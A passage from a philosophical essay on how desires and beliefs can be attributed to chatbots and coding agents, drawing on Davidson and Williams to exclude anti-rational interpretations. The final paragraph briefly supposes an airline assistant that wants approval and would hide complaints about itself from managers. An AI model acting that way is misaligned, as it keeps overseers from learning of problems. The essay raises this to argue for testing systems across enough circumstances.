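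More complex behavior rules out more interpretations, which is encouraging for coding agents because they do many more things than a chatbot that only writes replies. But complexity can't decide between interpretations that predict the same behavior. It can't rule out that the system is an anti-rational agent with the opposite desires, or that it wants to write exactly the words it writes. To exclude those interpretations, we need to appeal to what we mean by "desire" and require explanations that people can use.

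Davidson compared different interpretations to different units of measurement. Someone who says that a table is 2 metres long doesn't disagree with someone who says that it is about 6.6 feet long. Williams accepts the comparison as a warning that part of what we say about people's attitudes might be as arbitrary as the choice of a unit. To find out which parts are arbitrary, he asks what purposes we have in attributing attitudes. One is to find others we can reason with, and we can reason with them only if they respond to reasons in the right way.

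This purpose gives us another reason to reject the anti-rational interpretation. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine and we point out that it will harm the user, a chatbot that wants to help her will change its answer because of what we said. To interpret the chatbot as an anti-rational system that wants to harm her, we would have to say that our objection made the medicine more attractive to it and so led it to recommend something else. We could still predict the new answer, but we couldn't say that our objection gave the chatbot a reason to change it.

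The purpose doesn't settle whether the chatbot wants to help the user or wants her approval if both desires explain all its responses equally well. An interpretationist could then count as fact only what is true on all the best interpretations. Suppose that on each of them, the chatbot believes that the user's flight leaves at noon and intends to tell her when to leave for the airport. On this view, it has that belief and intention even if there is no fact about whether it ultimately wants to help her or wants her approval. It is also true that it wants one or the other, although neither "it wants to help her" nor "it wants her approval" is true.

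This is a sensible way to treat close rivals, but it works only if we have already excluded the wild interpretations. The ordinary interpretation of the woman with the umbrella shares very little with the wild ones apart from the umbrella. If we counted them all among the best, there would be almost no facts about what she wants.

New abilities can also change what the best interpretations of a system have in common. Suppose an airline's system only answers questions about flights. It may give the same answers whether it wants to help or wants approval, so there may be no need to choose between the two interpretations. If the airline then lets it decide which complaints managers see, a system that wants approval would have a reason to hide complaints about itself. If we could have simulated the new job convincingly beforehand, the two interpretations were never equally good, and we hadn't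 tested them in enough circumstances.
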